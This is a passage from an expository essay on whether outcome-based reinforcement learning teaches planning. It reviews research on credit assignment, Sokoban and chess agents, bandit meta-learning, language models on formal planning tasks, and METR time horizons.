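There are two separate problems here. The first is noise, because a good early action gets credit when the later steps happen to go well and blame when they go badly. Over enough attempts the good action still comes out ahead, so noise slows learning without pushing it in the wrong direction. The second is the problem in the A/B task. While the agent is still bad at the later steps, a good early action leads to worse results than a mediocre alternative, and averaging over more attempts doesn't correct this.

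Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on ALFWorld, a household simulated in text where an agent has to find objects and clean, heat or move them. The model succeeded on 76.7% of the tasks that an ideal agent could finish in four steps or fewer, but on only 53.5% of those that need more than seven. Throughout training, 39–47% of attempts completed at least one subgoal and then failed, and these earned no more reward than attempts that achieved nothing. At the peak, more than 40% of the actions that recurred in the same state across several attempts received credit in one attempt and blame in another. Some of this inconsistency is unavoidable, because even a perfect first step will sometimes precede a failure.

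The BEACON method gives credit for progress along the way. A program detects milestones, such as picking up an object, and splits each attempt into segments at those points. Every action in a segment that ends in a milestone earns a reward, which shrinks by 5% for each step from the action to the milestone. BEACON subtracts the average reward for attempts that reached the same milestone and adds the difference to the ordinary GRPO advantage. An agent that finds the right object and later drops it therefore still learns something about finding objects.

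With BEACON, the same model succeeded on 92.9% of the long tasks, compared with 53.5% for GRPO, and on 91.4% of all tasks, compared with 72.8%. The position of the milestones matters, since splitting attempts at random points gave a success rate of only 74.2%. The final outcome also matters, since success fell to 23.4% when the team removed the part of the advantage that compares whole attempts. Without it, the agent could learn to reach milestones in ways that led to failure later. Training the model to imitate ideal solutions gave a success rate of 43%.

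The paper reports identical figures for long tasks and for tasks that involve fetching two objects, so the long tasks appear to be all of that type, and the comparison between short and long tasks is partly a comparison between kinds of task. The team also used only one random seed. BEACON goes beyond outcome-based reinforcement learning, because engineers who knew what progress looks like in a household had to write the milestone detector. They didn't tell the agent how to reach a milestone, but a list of subgoals still partly describes a good plan.

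GRPO's score in that comparison also understates what rewarding outcomes can do. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same small model for up to 300 updates instead of 150. The model reached 85.9% across all ALFWorld tasks when every action in an attempt received the same credit for the outcome, apart from a small penalty for invalid commands. The conditions were more generous, with up to 50 steps per task instead of 30 and a score taken from the best point in training. Still, much of the gap between GRPO and BEACON may be due to training time.

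The paper's own method, GACA, reached 96.9% success without any milestones. It finds places where different attempts arrived at the same observation and compares the outcomes that followed to estimate the credit for each step. It then combines this estimate with the credit for the whole attempt, giving the estimate more weight where the model's response was unusually improbable. Shuffling these weights among the steps of an attempt lowered success to 88.5%, so the gain depends on giving the right steps more weight. GACA is better evidence for the first premise than BEACON, because nobody had to specify the subgoals.

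### Planning as finding a path

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain what a model learns from successful attempts that it wouldn't learn from reading examples. Their explanation covers a simplified kind of planning, in which they represent a task as a network of nodes joined by one-way links. Each node is a situation, each link is a legal move, and a plan is a path from a starting node to a target. One of their examples is Blocksworld, a standard planning test in which the agent rearranges stacked blocks one at a time. Four blocks have 73 possible arrangements, so the network has 73 nodes.

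To choose a good next node, a model needs to know which nodes it can move to and which of those can eventually lead to the target. The team first trained a very small transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) to imitate random correct paths. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on start-target pairs it had already seen, and tested it on new pairs from the same network of nodes.

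Their first theorem describes what imitation teaches. It assumes that the model's choice depends only on the target and the current node, an assumption that the model's internal activity roughly confirmed. For each such combination, the best imitator copies the frequencies in the training text. If 70% of the example paths to node 9 that pass through node 4 go next to node 6, the model goes to node 6 with probability 0.7. If the text contains no path to node 9 through node 4, any choice fits the data equally well. The text may show that 4 leads to 6 and, in another path, that 6 leads to 9, but imitation does not train the model to combine the two. In Blocksworld, the training text included every legal move at least once, but the model still failed to learn some of the rare ones properly.

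Reinforcement learning corrects this through exploration. With a reward of 1 for a correct path, 0 for an incorrect one and no KL penalty, policy gradient training is equivalent to imitation training on the model's own correct paths. The reward only selects which attempts to copy. Training on these attempts helps because a model that sometimes tries a new route will sometimes find one that works, and that route then joins the training data. In the experiments, further imitation of the original examples made the model worse on unseen pairs, while policy gradient training made it better.

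This is the clearest support for the first premise among these results, because the model receives no theory and no new examples from people, only a verdict on each path it tries. The equivalence also shows a limit of the method, which can copy only what the model has managed to produce.

Policy gradient training steadily reduces the variety of a model's solutions. Suppose two routes to a target are equally good and the model already makes no mistakes. If it happens to take the first route more often in one batch of attempts, training makes that route more likely in the next. The logits don't change on average, but random fluctuations accumulate because nothing corrects them. The team proved that the expected distance from an even spread over the good moves never shrinks. By the end of training, their model produced only one path for each pair. It was still perfect on the training pairs,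 but its accuracy on new pairs had begun to fall.

The theorem covers the simplest version of the method, which has no baseline. Under GRPO, when every attempt in a group succeeds, each has an advantage of zero, so this drift should stop once the model is always right, although it can happen before then. A KL penalty also preserves variety by keeping the model close to its starting point. This helps if the starting model already gives good moves a reasonable probability, but otherwise the penalty keeps those moves unlikely and limits how much the model can improve.

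Q-learning, an older method that developers rarely use for language models, instead treats the model's score for each next node as an estimate of a Q-value. After each step, training applies the Bellman equation by moving its estimate for the chosen node towards the reward plus the highest score available from that node.

When Q-learning rewarded only a correct complete path, its accuracy fell to nearly zero, even on the training pairs. The update scores each step by the best score available from the node it leads to, with no penalty for reaching that node by an illegal jump. So all moves towards a given target, except the final one onto it, end up with the same score. The team fixed this by rewarding the model for reaching the target and subtracting a point for every illegal move.

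The scores then settled at 1 for a legal move to a node that can lead to the target, 0 for a move that meets only one of those conditions, and −1 for a move that meets neither. All the good moves score the same, so the model's answers stay varied. The model also did considerably better on new pairs than the one trained with policy gradient, and it could learn from attempts made by an earlier version of itself. In the proof, scores become accurate in the same order as in the A/B task, first next to the target, then one step further back, and so on to the start.

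Q-learning therefore recovered the structure of the whole network, but only with feedback on each move. The policy gradient method learned a narrower skill, though it needed feedback only on the final outcome. Developers mostly use policy gradient methods, so this second result is more relevant to current models.

The networks in this work are small, with 100 nodes in the main experiments, and the model had a single layer. The Blocksworld experiment used every pair of arrangements in training, so it can't show whether the model would handle new ones. The main experiments did test new pairs, but they came from a network the model had already practised on. The model had also read correct paths before reinforcement learning began, so it could already succeed some of the time.

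## Planning learned without any text

Unlike language models, agents that learn games from scratch are not trained on text before reinforcement learning begins. Their networks start with random weights and receive only a view of the game, a set of possible moves and a reward. If such an agent learns to plan, it does so without texts on decision theory or the far more common texts in which somebody plans something. But its designers may have built in the planning, so agents without built-in planning give clearer evidence.

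### Agents with a built-in search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. The search explores possible continuations, visits the better-looking ones more often, and plays the move it visited most. Such a program learns from games against itself. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's visit counts, and its estimates closer to the games' final results (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*).

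AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns a model of its environment and runs the same kind of search using that model.

Neither program reads any text, and both plan extremely well. But people who understood sequential decisions wrote the programs' search procedures, so their performance can't show that reward alone produces planning. Better evidence comes from model-free agents, which are policies trained by reward, with no search procedure and no explicit model of how actions change the world.

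### The Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. The general puzzle is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects to find an efficient method for solving every level.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a model-free agent on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The agent was therefore rewarded for progress as well as for finishing, but the point for each box was sometimes misleading, because placing the nearest box first can block the way for the others.

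The network is called DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, and three layers update this memory three times before each move. The design allows more computation per move, but it doesn't specify a plan or a way to search for one.

After a billion steps of practice, DRC solved 99% of levels it had never seen. I2A, an agent that simulates the future with an explicit model, solved 84% in the same comparison. A value iteration network, whose structure copies dynamic programming, solved 56%. That structure helped the network learn faster on an easier task, finding a way through a grid of obstacles. After a million steps it solved 80% of mazes, compared with DRC's 30%, but after ten million steps DRC solved 99% and the network 97%.

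Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, reasoning that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time to think. DRC passed all three tests. With seven boxes on the board instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5%. When it trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, it did only 6.5% worse on new levels than on familiar ones. A memorised response to the board wouldn't improve with waiting, but when the team made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

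The variety of Sokoban levels probably matters a lot here. Wang and colleagues found that policy gradient training on a single network of nodes gave a model a rather narrow skill, whereas each Sokoban level is in effect a new network of positions and moves.

### Reading the plans and changing them

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside the DRC network to find out whether it plans or relies on a large collection of rules of thumb. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

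They guessed that the network might record what was going to happen on every square. One label gave the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another gave the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label could be up, down, left, right or never.

The team looked for these labels with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. In each layer, the network's memory holds 32 numbers for every square. A probe has five lists of 32 weights, one list for each value of the label. For each list, it multiplies the 32 numbers by the corresponding weights and adds up the results, then picks the value with the highest total. The team fitted the weights on recordings of 3,000 games, using later moves to determine the correct labels, and tested the probes on 1,000 games from other levels.

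A probe this small is unlikely to work out a plan by itself. To check this, the team trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the network's memory, and these did far worse. Letting the memory probes also read the neighbouring squares barely improved them, so the network apparently stores its prediction about a square at that square.

The decoded labels, drawn as arrows on the board, formed paths from boxes to targets. As the network computed, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and did so for several boxes at once. Bush and colleagues think this strongly resembles a parallel version of bidirectional search, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. In some levels, the network first produced an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the team made the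 agent wait for five steps, the arrows became better predictions of its later actions.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the team also tried changing the plans. They made levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's 32 weights for "never" to the network's memory at the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the direction that led along the long route at the start of that route. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

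The experiment covered 200 levels where the agent had to choose its own path and 200 where it had to choose a path for a box. In the network's third layer, the intervention worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's path and 80.6% for the box's, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random weights of similar size. In the first layer, it redirected boxes only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random weights. After a successful intervention, the decoded arrows could also show a new plan along the long route, so the intervention seems to have changed more than the next move.

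Bush and colleagues also examined the network every million steps early in training. Extra waiting time began to help the agent reliably only once its plans could be decoded well with probes, as expected if the agent was using the time to improve those plans.

There is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it comes mainly from examples in which a better plan replaced a bad one.

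### How the network builds a plan

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on a DRC network they had trained, but with hard levels instead of handmade ones. Their probe predicted box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Interventions meant to send a box in a chosen direction succeeded 49% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when the team counted success in any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level.

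The agent also often walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though it lost reward with every step. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other games. Giving the agent six steps of waiting time first removed about 75% of the early circles. The researchers then trained new versions that had a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these versions replaced many of the circles with waiting.

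The agent had therefore learned to take time to think before making a move it couldn't undo. Without extra time, it had been placing its first box about four steps too early on the levels that it solved only with that time. Through practice, the agent had found a workable way to decide when to stop calculating, a problem that leads decision theory into a regress.

The 2024 paper found no sign that the network scores several complete plans and picks the best, but it reported low confidence in this negative result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the network's method from its weights. Certain parts of the network's memory, called path channels, each stand for one direction. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right.

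The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time. If "right" is active at one square, the weights activate it at the next square to the right. The weights therefore encode where a move leads, which is part of a model of the game, even though nobody gave the agent one. Other weights extend paths backwards from the targets. At a wall, the network adds a negative value that spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps, so another route can emerge. If two directions are active at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

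To check this account, the team wiped what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while wiping 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%. The team also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, could then solve a level on a 40 × 40 board.

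The network's method differs somewhat from the textbook one. In the Bellman equation, a longer route is worth less because each extra step carries a penalty. The path channels don't seem to record this penalty. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to its target sooner and then suppress competing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. An agent can evidently behave much as it would if it used the Bellman equation while calculating something else, at least until someone finds a case where the two methods lead to different choices.

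### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine built like AlphaZero. For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the engine's search and studied its neural network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In each puzzle, they looked for traces of the third move in the best line, which is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply.

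The researchers mainly used activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the network's activity at one square from the altered version into the original and measured how much less likely the correct first move became. Copying the activity at the square where the third move would land had an effect equivalent to lowering the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. This was more than three times the average effect for the most influential unrelated square. A probe could also identify the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

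*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, and evidence that the network processes alternative lines of play.

The network was trained without any chess writing, but it didn't learn from reward alone. Jenner and colleagues note that its developers trained it to match the output of a tree search run by an earlier version of Leela, so it was given the results of the search but not the steps. This makes it weaker evidence than DRC that reward can produce planning, but it is relevant to the objection that a language model learns planning from examples in its corpus. Imitating a good planner's choices was enough to produce some look-ahead, without any statement of the principles behind those choices.

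A network that can look ahead doesn't always use the result. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers had the right move but its final output didn't. The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these positions, and in 97% of them the network's estimate of the outcome favoured the correct move over the one it chose. The final layers tended to replace sacrifices and other forcing moves with safer ones. Weakening this preference for safety recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. This looks like a version of the knowing-doing gap in a network that doesn't use language.

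### Exploration close to the theoretical best

The bandit problems in which Gemma2 explored too little also have an exact solution, if the agent knows how the problems are generated. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a probability distribution over the possible payouts of each button, updates it after every press, and chooses the button with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what it would learn from pressing it.

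Suppose that each button pays 1 point with a fixed but unknown probability, and that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Button A has paid 6 times in 11 presses, button B is untried, and two presses remain. The chance that a button pays next is

(wins + 1) / (presses + 2)

which gives 7/13, or about 0.54, for A and 0.5 for B. A greedy agent presses A. But the agent can choose again after seeing the result, so the expected totals are

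A first: 7/13 + (7/13)(8/14) + (6/13)(1/2) ≈ 1.08

B first: 1/2 + (1/2)(2/3) + (1/2)(7/13) ≈ 1.10

Pressing B first is better, even though B is less likely to give a reward. If B gives a reward, the agent presses it again, and if not, it goes back to A. The number of possible futures grows quickly with the number of presses left.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether a network could learn to make such choices from reward. They trained small networks with memory on two-button games lasting 20 steps. Each game had new payouts, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, so the agent had to work out the better button in each game. They used a policy gradient and gave the networks no examples of optimal choices.

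The trained networks earned almost exactly as much as the Bayes-optimal agent in all four kinds of bandit game. Separate training runs began differently but converged on the same behaviour. Earlier theoretical work had predicted this. Training raises the average reward over games drawn from the designers' distribution, and a Bayes-optimal agent that starts from the same distribution maximises that average. If training finds the best possible policy, that policy must therefore be Bayes-optimal.

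Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of agent keep in memory. In a game with yes-or-no payouts, the optimal agent needs only the number of wins and losses for each button. The team could translate the trained networks' memories into the optimal agent's records and recover nearly the same performance. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks also stored details that made no difference, such as the order of wins and losses. The match between memories is weaker evidence than the match in rewards, because the memories of untrained bandit networks often translated about as well.

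These networks are implicitly competent in a central part of sequential decision theory but can't state any of it. The people who designed the training and calculated the optimal choices for comparison still brought the theory into the experiment.

### Small worlds and long practice

These agents show that planning doesn't require text about decision theory. But they learned to plan under conditions that are missing from most useful work. DRC practised for a billion steps, or more than eight million Sokoban games of at most 120 steps each. The simulator's rules never changed, and each attempt took very little compute.

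The variety of training levels also mattered. Agents that Guez and colleagues trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels, apparently because the set had too few easy levels to help them progress to harder ones.

The choice of network also helped, because DRC's design suits Sokoban unusually well. DRC solved 99% of the levels, while an otherwise similar network whose memory wasn't arranged as a grid solved 74%. Other networks can learn to plan too, since Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a more ordinary image-processing network.

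DRC could handle larger boards only after the 2024 study replaced the network's output stage, and the modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels in which both sides were longer than 10 squares. These results do not show that a skill learned in Sokoban transfers to an unrelated task, such as organising a conference. The bandit networks are narrower still, because each is optimal only for the distribution of games it trained on.

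Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used a richer setting called ForageWorld, where an agent must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators while seeing only a small part of a 96 × 96 map at a time. Their model-free agents explored each new map and then returned to good feeding places by direct routes. A probe could estimate an agent's position up to 50–100 steps into the future, but only if the agent had been trained to report its current position as well as to earn reward. The team also didn't change the decoded positions to see whether the agents would go somewhere else, so this is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results.

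A language model may not acquire planning in the way these agents did. It starts reinforcement learning with habits learned from its training text, and it can plan in written words as well as in its internal activity. Its tasks are also much harder to learn from scratch. An untrained Sokoban agent will sometimes push a box onto a target by accident and earn a point, but a network that picks tokens at random has almost no chance of repairing a program.

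## How far reinforcement learning has improved planning in language models

The second premise is that rewarding outcomes on long tasks produces planning ability. The Sokoban and bandit agents support this premise in small environments, but text filtering would apply to language models, whose tasks are far more varied. These models have become much better at planning in the past few years. Reinforcement learning's share of the improvement is harder to determine because developers usually change several things at once.

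### A formal planning task

Planning researchers write problems in a formal notation called the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the domain, meaning the kinds of fact that can be true and the actions available. Another gives the objects, starting facts and goal of a particular task. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) explains the notation with a delivery problem like this one.

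A truck and a package are in Paris, a route joins Paris to London, and the package has to get to London. There are three actions:

- Load requires the truck and the package to be in the same city, and puts the package in the truck.
- Drive requires a route from the truck's city to another, and moves the truck there.
- Unload requires the package to be in the truck, and leaves it in the truck's city.

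The plan "load, drive, unload" works, but "drive, load, unload" fails at the second step because the truck is already in the destination city and the package is still in Paris. A program called a validator can check any plan this way. It checks that each action is allowed, updates the facts after it, and finally checks the goal, so nobody has to judge whether the plan looks sensible.

### Language models against classical planners

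Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. The domains come from the 2023 International Planning Competition and include Sokoban, Blocksworld and a transport problem. Each model received the two files, solved examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools, so it could not write and run a planning program.

For comparison, the team ran classical planners, programs that search for a valid sequence of actions. Each had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task. The best, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track at the 2023 competition.

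The team also made a second version of every task, replacing all the names with random strings. "Truck" and "drive" might become "xq7" and "b3k". The logic stays the same, so a classical planner does equally well, but a language model can no longer use what it learned about trucks from its training text.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
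| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Earlier language models often failed on a standard Blocksworld test with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. Several influential papers concluded that language models can't plan, which was true of the models of their time. The new tasks include Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps in another domain.

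Random names didn't always hide the domain. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified Sokoban from the structure of the rules, and it did the same with Blocksworld, Transport and Floortile, a floor-painting domain, but never with the other four. With random names, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it had relied on remembering similar problems, the random names should have hurt it more in the domains it didn't recognise.

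A solved task doesn't always show that a model weighed the later consequences of its actions. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block onto the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works and needs very little look-ahead. The language models did best in domains with repetitive sequences of actions, such as Childsnack, where Gemini solved 44 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23.

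Gemini was weaker in Sokoban, where a bad push can make a level unsolvable. It solved 15 tasks, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The 15 valid Sokoban plans are still decent evidence of planning, because the levels were new and no simple procedure solves Sokoban.

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Classical planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan. They typically solve these tasks in seconds on one processor core, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips.

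### What changed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5

GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause is GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. But the two models may also differ in size, pretraining text and how long they work on an answer, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that training.

Later figures from OpenAI make better pretraining a less likely explanation. The company published the perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) of its models before post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

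The figures have weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period, which can affect the measure, and tested on only a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Even if the figures are right, post-training includes demonstrations as well as reinforcement learning. Two models can also predict text equally well on average after training on very different amounts of worked reasoning.

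DeepSeek-R1-Zero gives a cleaner comparison. Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, without first training it on demonstrations. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems, and for following a required layout that separated the reasoning from the answer. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the original January 2025 report.

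The model's answers also grew much longer during training. It increasingly went back over its steps and tried other approaches, although the reward did not directly depend on either habit. The starting and trained models differ only in reinforcement learning, so something in that training caused the gain. Part of the gain may come from learning to answer questions, which a model trained only to continue text doesn't do reliably. The comparison also doesn't show whether the ability was already latent in the base model.

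A competition problem resembles a planning task in that an early step may be useful only because of what it makes possible later. But the solver can cross out a bad step without consequence, and the outside world doesn't change while they work. Corrêa and colleagues tested the later DeepSeek-R1, whose training included demonstrations as well as reinforcement learning, and did not test its base model. The 157 tasks it solved therefore can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

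### Three hundred planning problems

A more direct test is to train one model on planning problems and see whether it improves at other planning problems. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with GRPO and the open model Qwen-A3B-30B.

They first built a system that generates problems about practical matters such as staff rotas, production schedules and emergency response. Each problem combines a type of task with several constraints and has a checklist that a correct plan must satisfy. Twenty annotators helped design the categories and reviewed the problems.

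The problems are hard because decisions that look fine individually can conflict. On the full evaluation set, the best model, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, met 92% of the checklist items but produced a completely correct plan only 63% of the time. Most of the failed plans the team analysed contained a wrong calculation or assignment, such as a shift given to the wrong person, and few failed because of their format.

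The team trained the model on only 300 problems, then tested it on TravelPlanner and ChinaTravel, two existing tests in which a model has to arrange a trip within a budget and other constraints. The share of completely correct plans rose from 28.9% to 46.9% on TravelPlanner and from 50.9% to 58.4% on ChinaTravel.

A second copy of the model had the same kind of training on a similar number of problems that the annotators had written from scratch, and it reached only 33.9% and 52.4%. Reinforcement learning helped in both cases, but the choice of problems made a large difference.

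Zhao and colleagues think the generated problems worked better partly because most had one clearly best solution. When many mediocre plans earn some reward, a model can learn to satisfy individual requirements without making the whole plan fit together. An earlier batch of about 1,000 generated problems produced no clear gain and made the model worse at following instructions. The team also trained a copy on generated problems with less clear-cut solutions. On three tests of following complicated instructions, its average score rose by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for the copy trained on the main set. The difference supports their explanation, though they acknowledge it needs more systematic experiments.

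The skill transferred to new tests, but the training problems included a category for routes and travel, so the results do not show transfer to an entirely new kind of planning. The gains in following instructions suggest somewhat wider transfer. The starting model had also been trained on an ordinary corpus, which presumably contained decision theory and many plans.

None of the copies in that experiment learned from demonstrations instead of rewards. *CARL* (2026) compared the two methods on several planning benchmarks and found that reinforcement learning improved planning more. It suggests two reasons. First, the benchmarks' example solutions often contain only the finished plan, without the thinking behind it. Second, they usually give one plan even where many would work, so a model may memorise that plan. The second reason fits Wang and colleagues' finding that small networks trained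 by imitation reproduced the example paths but did not learn to combine them.

### Arranging a trip with tools

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a form of TravelPlanner in which the model has to look up the information itself, with six tools that search a local database for flights, accommodation and so on. At each turn the model writes its reasoning and calls a tool, and it finishes by writing an itinerary. To succeed, the itinerary must meet every requirement the traveller stated, such as the budget, as well as common-sense ones, such as not inventing a hotel. Even leading models such as Kimi-K2.5 succeeded less than 15% of the time.

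The team first trained three small Qwen2.5 models to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a much stronger model. These attempts averaged nine tool calls each. The team then trained the models with GRPO on 1,000 other requests and tested them on a further 1,000.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After imitation | After reward for complete success only | Best result with any of four rewards |
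|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.0% | 6.9% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 0.0% | 12.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% |

The team compared rewarding only complete success with three ways of giving partial credit for the requirements an itinerary met. They conclude that rewarding success alone is insufficient for long tasks, because it never gave the best result. Their results hardly support so strong a conclusion. With 1,000 test requests, chance alone could easily produce a gap of two points, and at 7 billion parameters the reward for success alone raised the score by 41 points over imitation. All four rewards were based only on the finished itinerary, so the model got no direct feedback on individual steps, such as which flight to look up first.

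The mixture of tasks mattered more than the choice of reward. The 3-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, but only 25.9% after training on hard ones. It succeeded so rarely on the hard requests that it had little to learn from. Increasing the number of training requests from 100 to 1,000 raised the success rate from 37.5% to 49.9%, and a further increase to 2,000 added less than a percentage point.

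The team also compared GRPO with two methods that explore more. Both helped the smallest model, but plain GRPO did best on the largest. In another experiment, they made tools fail at random during training. The model handled failure rates of up to 5%, but at 10% it learned more slowly and ended up clearly worse.

This is strong evidence that practice can make a small model much better at a long task, including on requests it hasn't seen. There is weaker evidence that the ability carries over to other kinds of task. Wu and colleagues tested the trained models on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search engine as the only tool. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% after imitation and between 36.7% and 42.9% after reinforcement learning, depending on the reward. Practice at planning trips therefore mostly left it slightly worse at searching for facts. The smallest model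 improved, from 11.5% to as much as 25.6%. But answering factual questions doesn't require much planning, and the team did not test the models on a different kind of planning task.

The scores from this experiment aren't comparable with those in *PlanningBench*, where an untrained 30-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% on TravelPlanner. Much stronger models scored below 15% on TravelPlanner in this experiment, so the two teams must have run the test under different conditions.

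### How long tasks go wrong

Small errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes 82% of ten-step tasks, 36% of 50-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic for them, but they also make errors that ruin all the later steps.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied these failures in more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude. They measured a task's length by the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so repeating a failed action doesn't make the task count as longer. Finding and buying a pair of headphones on a website, for example, takes eight actions. They lengthened tasks in small stages by inserting extra steps or combining several tasks into one. The tasks involved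 websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures became the main causes of failure. In one planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. In memory failures, agents lost track of constraints given at the start. The task length at which agents failed varied considerably. A simulated robot might reliably make one movement but fail completely at a sequence of three, while agents on websites could handle a similar number of steps without trouble.

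Another language model classified most of the failures. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 40 attempts, somewhat better than the experts agreed with each other. The paper concludes that larger base models won't be enough, and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. The counts show which failures are common, but not whether more pretraining or more reinforcement learning would fix them.

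### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress on long tasks mainly by the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Gary Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR measured a horizon of up to 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It found that some capabilities were still improving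 exponentially, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

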